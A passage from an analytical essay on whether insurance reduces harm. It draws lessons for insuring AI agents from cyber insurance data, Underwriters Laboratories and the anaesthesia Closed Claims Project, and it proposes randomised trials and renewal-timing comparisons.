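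The German insurers' association, the GDV, says in *Cyberabwehr stärken, Stabilität sichern* that about 20% of companies report in surveys that they have been victims of cyberattacks, but only 3% of insured companies are affected each year. It credits insurers' security requirements and training for the difference. Another possible explanation is that insurers select safer customers. The GDV says two-thirds of German companies are so poorly protected that they can't readily get cyber insurance, and only about 5% have it.

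Selection alone could produce that result. Suppose the well-protected third of companies have a 3% yearly chance of an attack and the rest have a 28.5% chance. The average is 20%, but an insurer that accepts only the well-protected third will see a rate of 3% even if it never improves anyone's security. The figures may also cover different periods. If the surveys asked whether a company had ever been a victim, a 3% yearly chance of attack would lead to about 19% of companies answering yes after seven years.

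Selection less easily explains why insured losses grew more slowly. It could do so only if insurers became choosier during the four years or attackers turned towards companies without insurance. Both are plausible. Insurers tightened their requirements after the ransomware surge, and Allianz says attackers are moving to smaller companies with weaker defences. According to ZEW's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks*, about two-thirds of large businesses in Germany's information economy have cyber insurance, compared with 46% of small ones.

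But some of what looks like selection may be a benefit of insurance. A company that installs better backups to qualify for a policy is safer because of its insurer, even though it made the change before it was insured. Separating this effect from selection would require records of each company's security before it considered applying. Neither the loss ratios nor the German figures include such records, so they can't show whether cyber insurance reduces harm.

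### Underwriters Laboratories

Electric lighting caused so many fires in the late 19th century that insurers hired engineers to study it. One of them, William Merrill, inspected the electrical displays at the Chicago World's Fair in 1893. The next year he used insurers' money to open the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

Manufacturers sent products such as wires and switches to UL, whose engineers checked whether they overheated or caught fire. UL later let approved products carry its label and sent inspectors to factories to check that manufacturers hadn't changed the design. As insurers and city officials came to expect the label, manufacturers had a commercial reason to earn it. It is hard to say how many fires this prevented, because building rules and firefighting also improved over the same decades.

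UL could test electrical products because their faults were repeatable. If a switch overheated in the laboratory, others of the same design would probably overheat in a house. Insurers also had good reason to share the cost of testing, since they all covered buildings with the same dangerous switches. And because fires spread, an insurer that covered much of a street gained when any building on it became safer.

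A safe switch could still start a fire if an electrician installed it badly. The National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, set rules for wiring, and local inspectors enforced them. Insurers still reward this kind of enforcement. The Insurance Services Office scores how well communities adopt and enforce building codes, and property insurers use the scores when setting prices. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that up-to-date building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost, though that measures the value of the codes, not the scores.

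Several of these conditions don't hold for AI agents. A model provider can change an agent's behaviour after it has been tested. AIUC-1's quarterly tests help with this, but AIUC also sells insurance, which UL didn't. Giving an agent too much access is like bad wiring, but no inspector routinely checks for it.

Insurers may also have less reason to cooperate on AI agents than they did on fire. If better permissions protect only the booking operator's data, they do nothing for a neighbouring company. Insurers would have more reason to cooperate on groups of agents that trade with one another, where one agent's mistake could spread between companies. Trout and colleagues compare this danger to a fire and recommend a shared research body to study it.

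### The anaesthesia Closed Claims Project

Malpractice premiums for US anaesthesiologists rose sharply in the 1970s. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying malpractice insurers' files on claims they had settled or defended. Anaesthesiologists read the files, recorded the same details from each, and looked for common causes. Most hospitals had too few deaths to find a pattern, but the pooled files showed that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they weren't breathing properly.

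The project used these findings to recommend safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32% over the same period.

The fall in deaths is better evidence than a loss ratio because it measures harm to patients, whether or not anyone made a claim. But the comparison starts before the project did, and operating rooms were adopting monitors that detect a lack of oxygen during the same period. The project may have sped up that adoption without being the only cause.

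The change in claims is weaker evidence. If 56 of 100 claims involved death or brain damage, 75 more claims for minor injuries would lower that share to 32% without changing the number of severe claims.

The insurers could cooperate partly because the claims were closed, so a frank account of the mistake could no longer lose the case. Insurers of AI agents could likewise share their files, with names removed, after each claim ends, which would avoid much of the conflict over privilege. This would work only if their investigators had written down the facts.

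The delay would be a much bigger problem for insurers of agents than it was for anaesthesiologists. Doctors were still doing much the same job when a five-year-old claim closed, whereas an agent that caused a loss two years ago may have run on a model that no longer exists. Lessons about permissions, approvals and backups should last longer, because they depend less on the model. Trout and colleagues also expect AI error rates to be easier to share than cyber data, since they don't help hackers or identify anyone.

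Anaesthesiologists also had one professional society that could turn the findings into standards for almost everyone in the field. Banks, hotels and software companies that use agents have no similar body. Their insurers could pool loss data instead, which exceptions in US antitrust law allow, but cyber insurers were slow to do this. The major ones didn't form their data-sharing group, CyberAcuView, until 2021.

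### A trial with AI policyholders

A randomised trial could test whether insurance makes operators safer. Researchers could recruit small companies that use similar agents and have no AI cover, then divide them into three groups by lottery. They would offer the first group no insurance, the second subsidised cover without safety conditions, and the third the same cover with monitoring that the insurer checks.

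If the second group had more accidents than the first, the difference would measure moral hazard. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether insurance passes Trout's test. If the third group had fewer accidents than the second but more than the first, the sceptics would be right that the insurer had prevented only some of the extra accidents its own policy caused.

Researchers would need to compare all the companies in each group, including those that turned down the offer. Careful companies might be more likely to accept, so leaving out those that declined would let selection distort the result again. Researchers would also need to count harm the same way for insured and uninsured companies. The cloud companies that host the databases could record every deletion of live data that an operator had to reverse, so the count wouldn't depend on who made a claim.

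The trial would have to be large. If insurance with monitoring cut the yearly chance of a serious loss from 4% to 3%, researchers would need about 5,300 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference in one year, even if every company offered the insurance accepted it. If only half accepted, researchers would need more than 22,000 in each group. Measuring near misses instead would allow a smaller trial. If 40% of uninsured operators and 30% of those with checked monitoring had a near miss during the year, about 350 companies in each group would be enough, assuming full acceptance.

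AI exclusions may offer an easier way to test whether insurance reduces harm. Suppose an insurer adds a broad AI exclusion to every E&O policy at its next renewal. Operators that renew in January lose their AI cover nine months before those that renew in October, for reasons unrelated to how safe they are. If the January group has fewer accidents than the October group during those nine months, moral hazard was the stronger effect. If it has more, the insurer had been preventing losses. The comparison would fail if the insurer let its safest customers keep their cover, or if many operators in the January group bought replacement policies.
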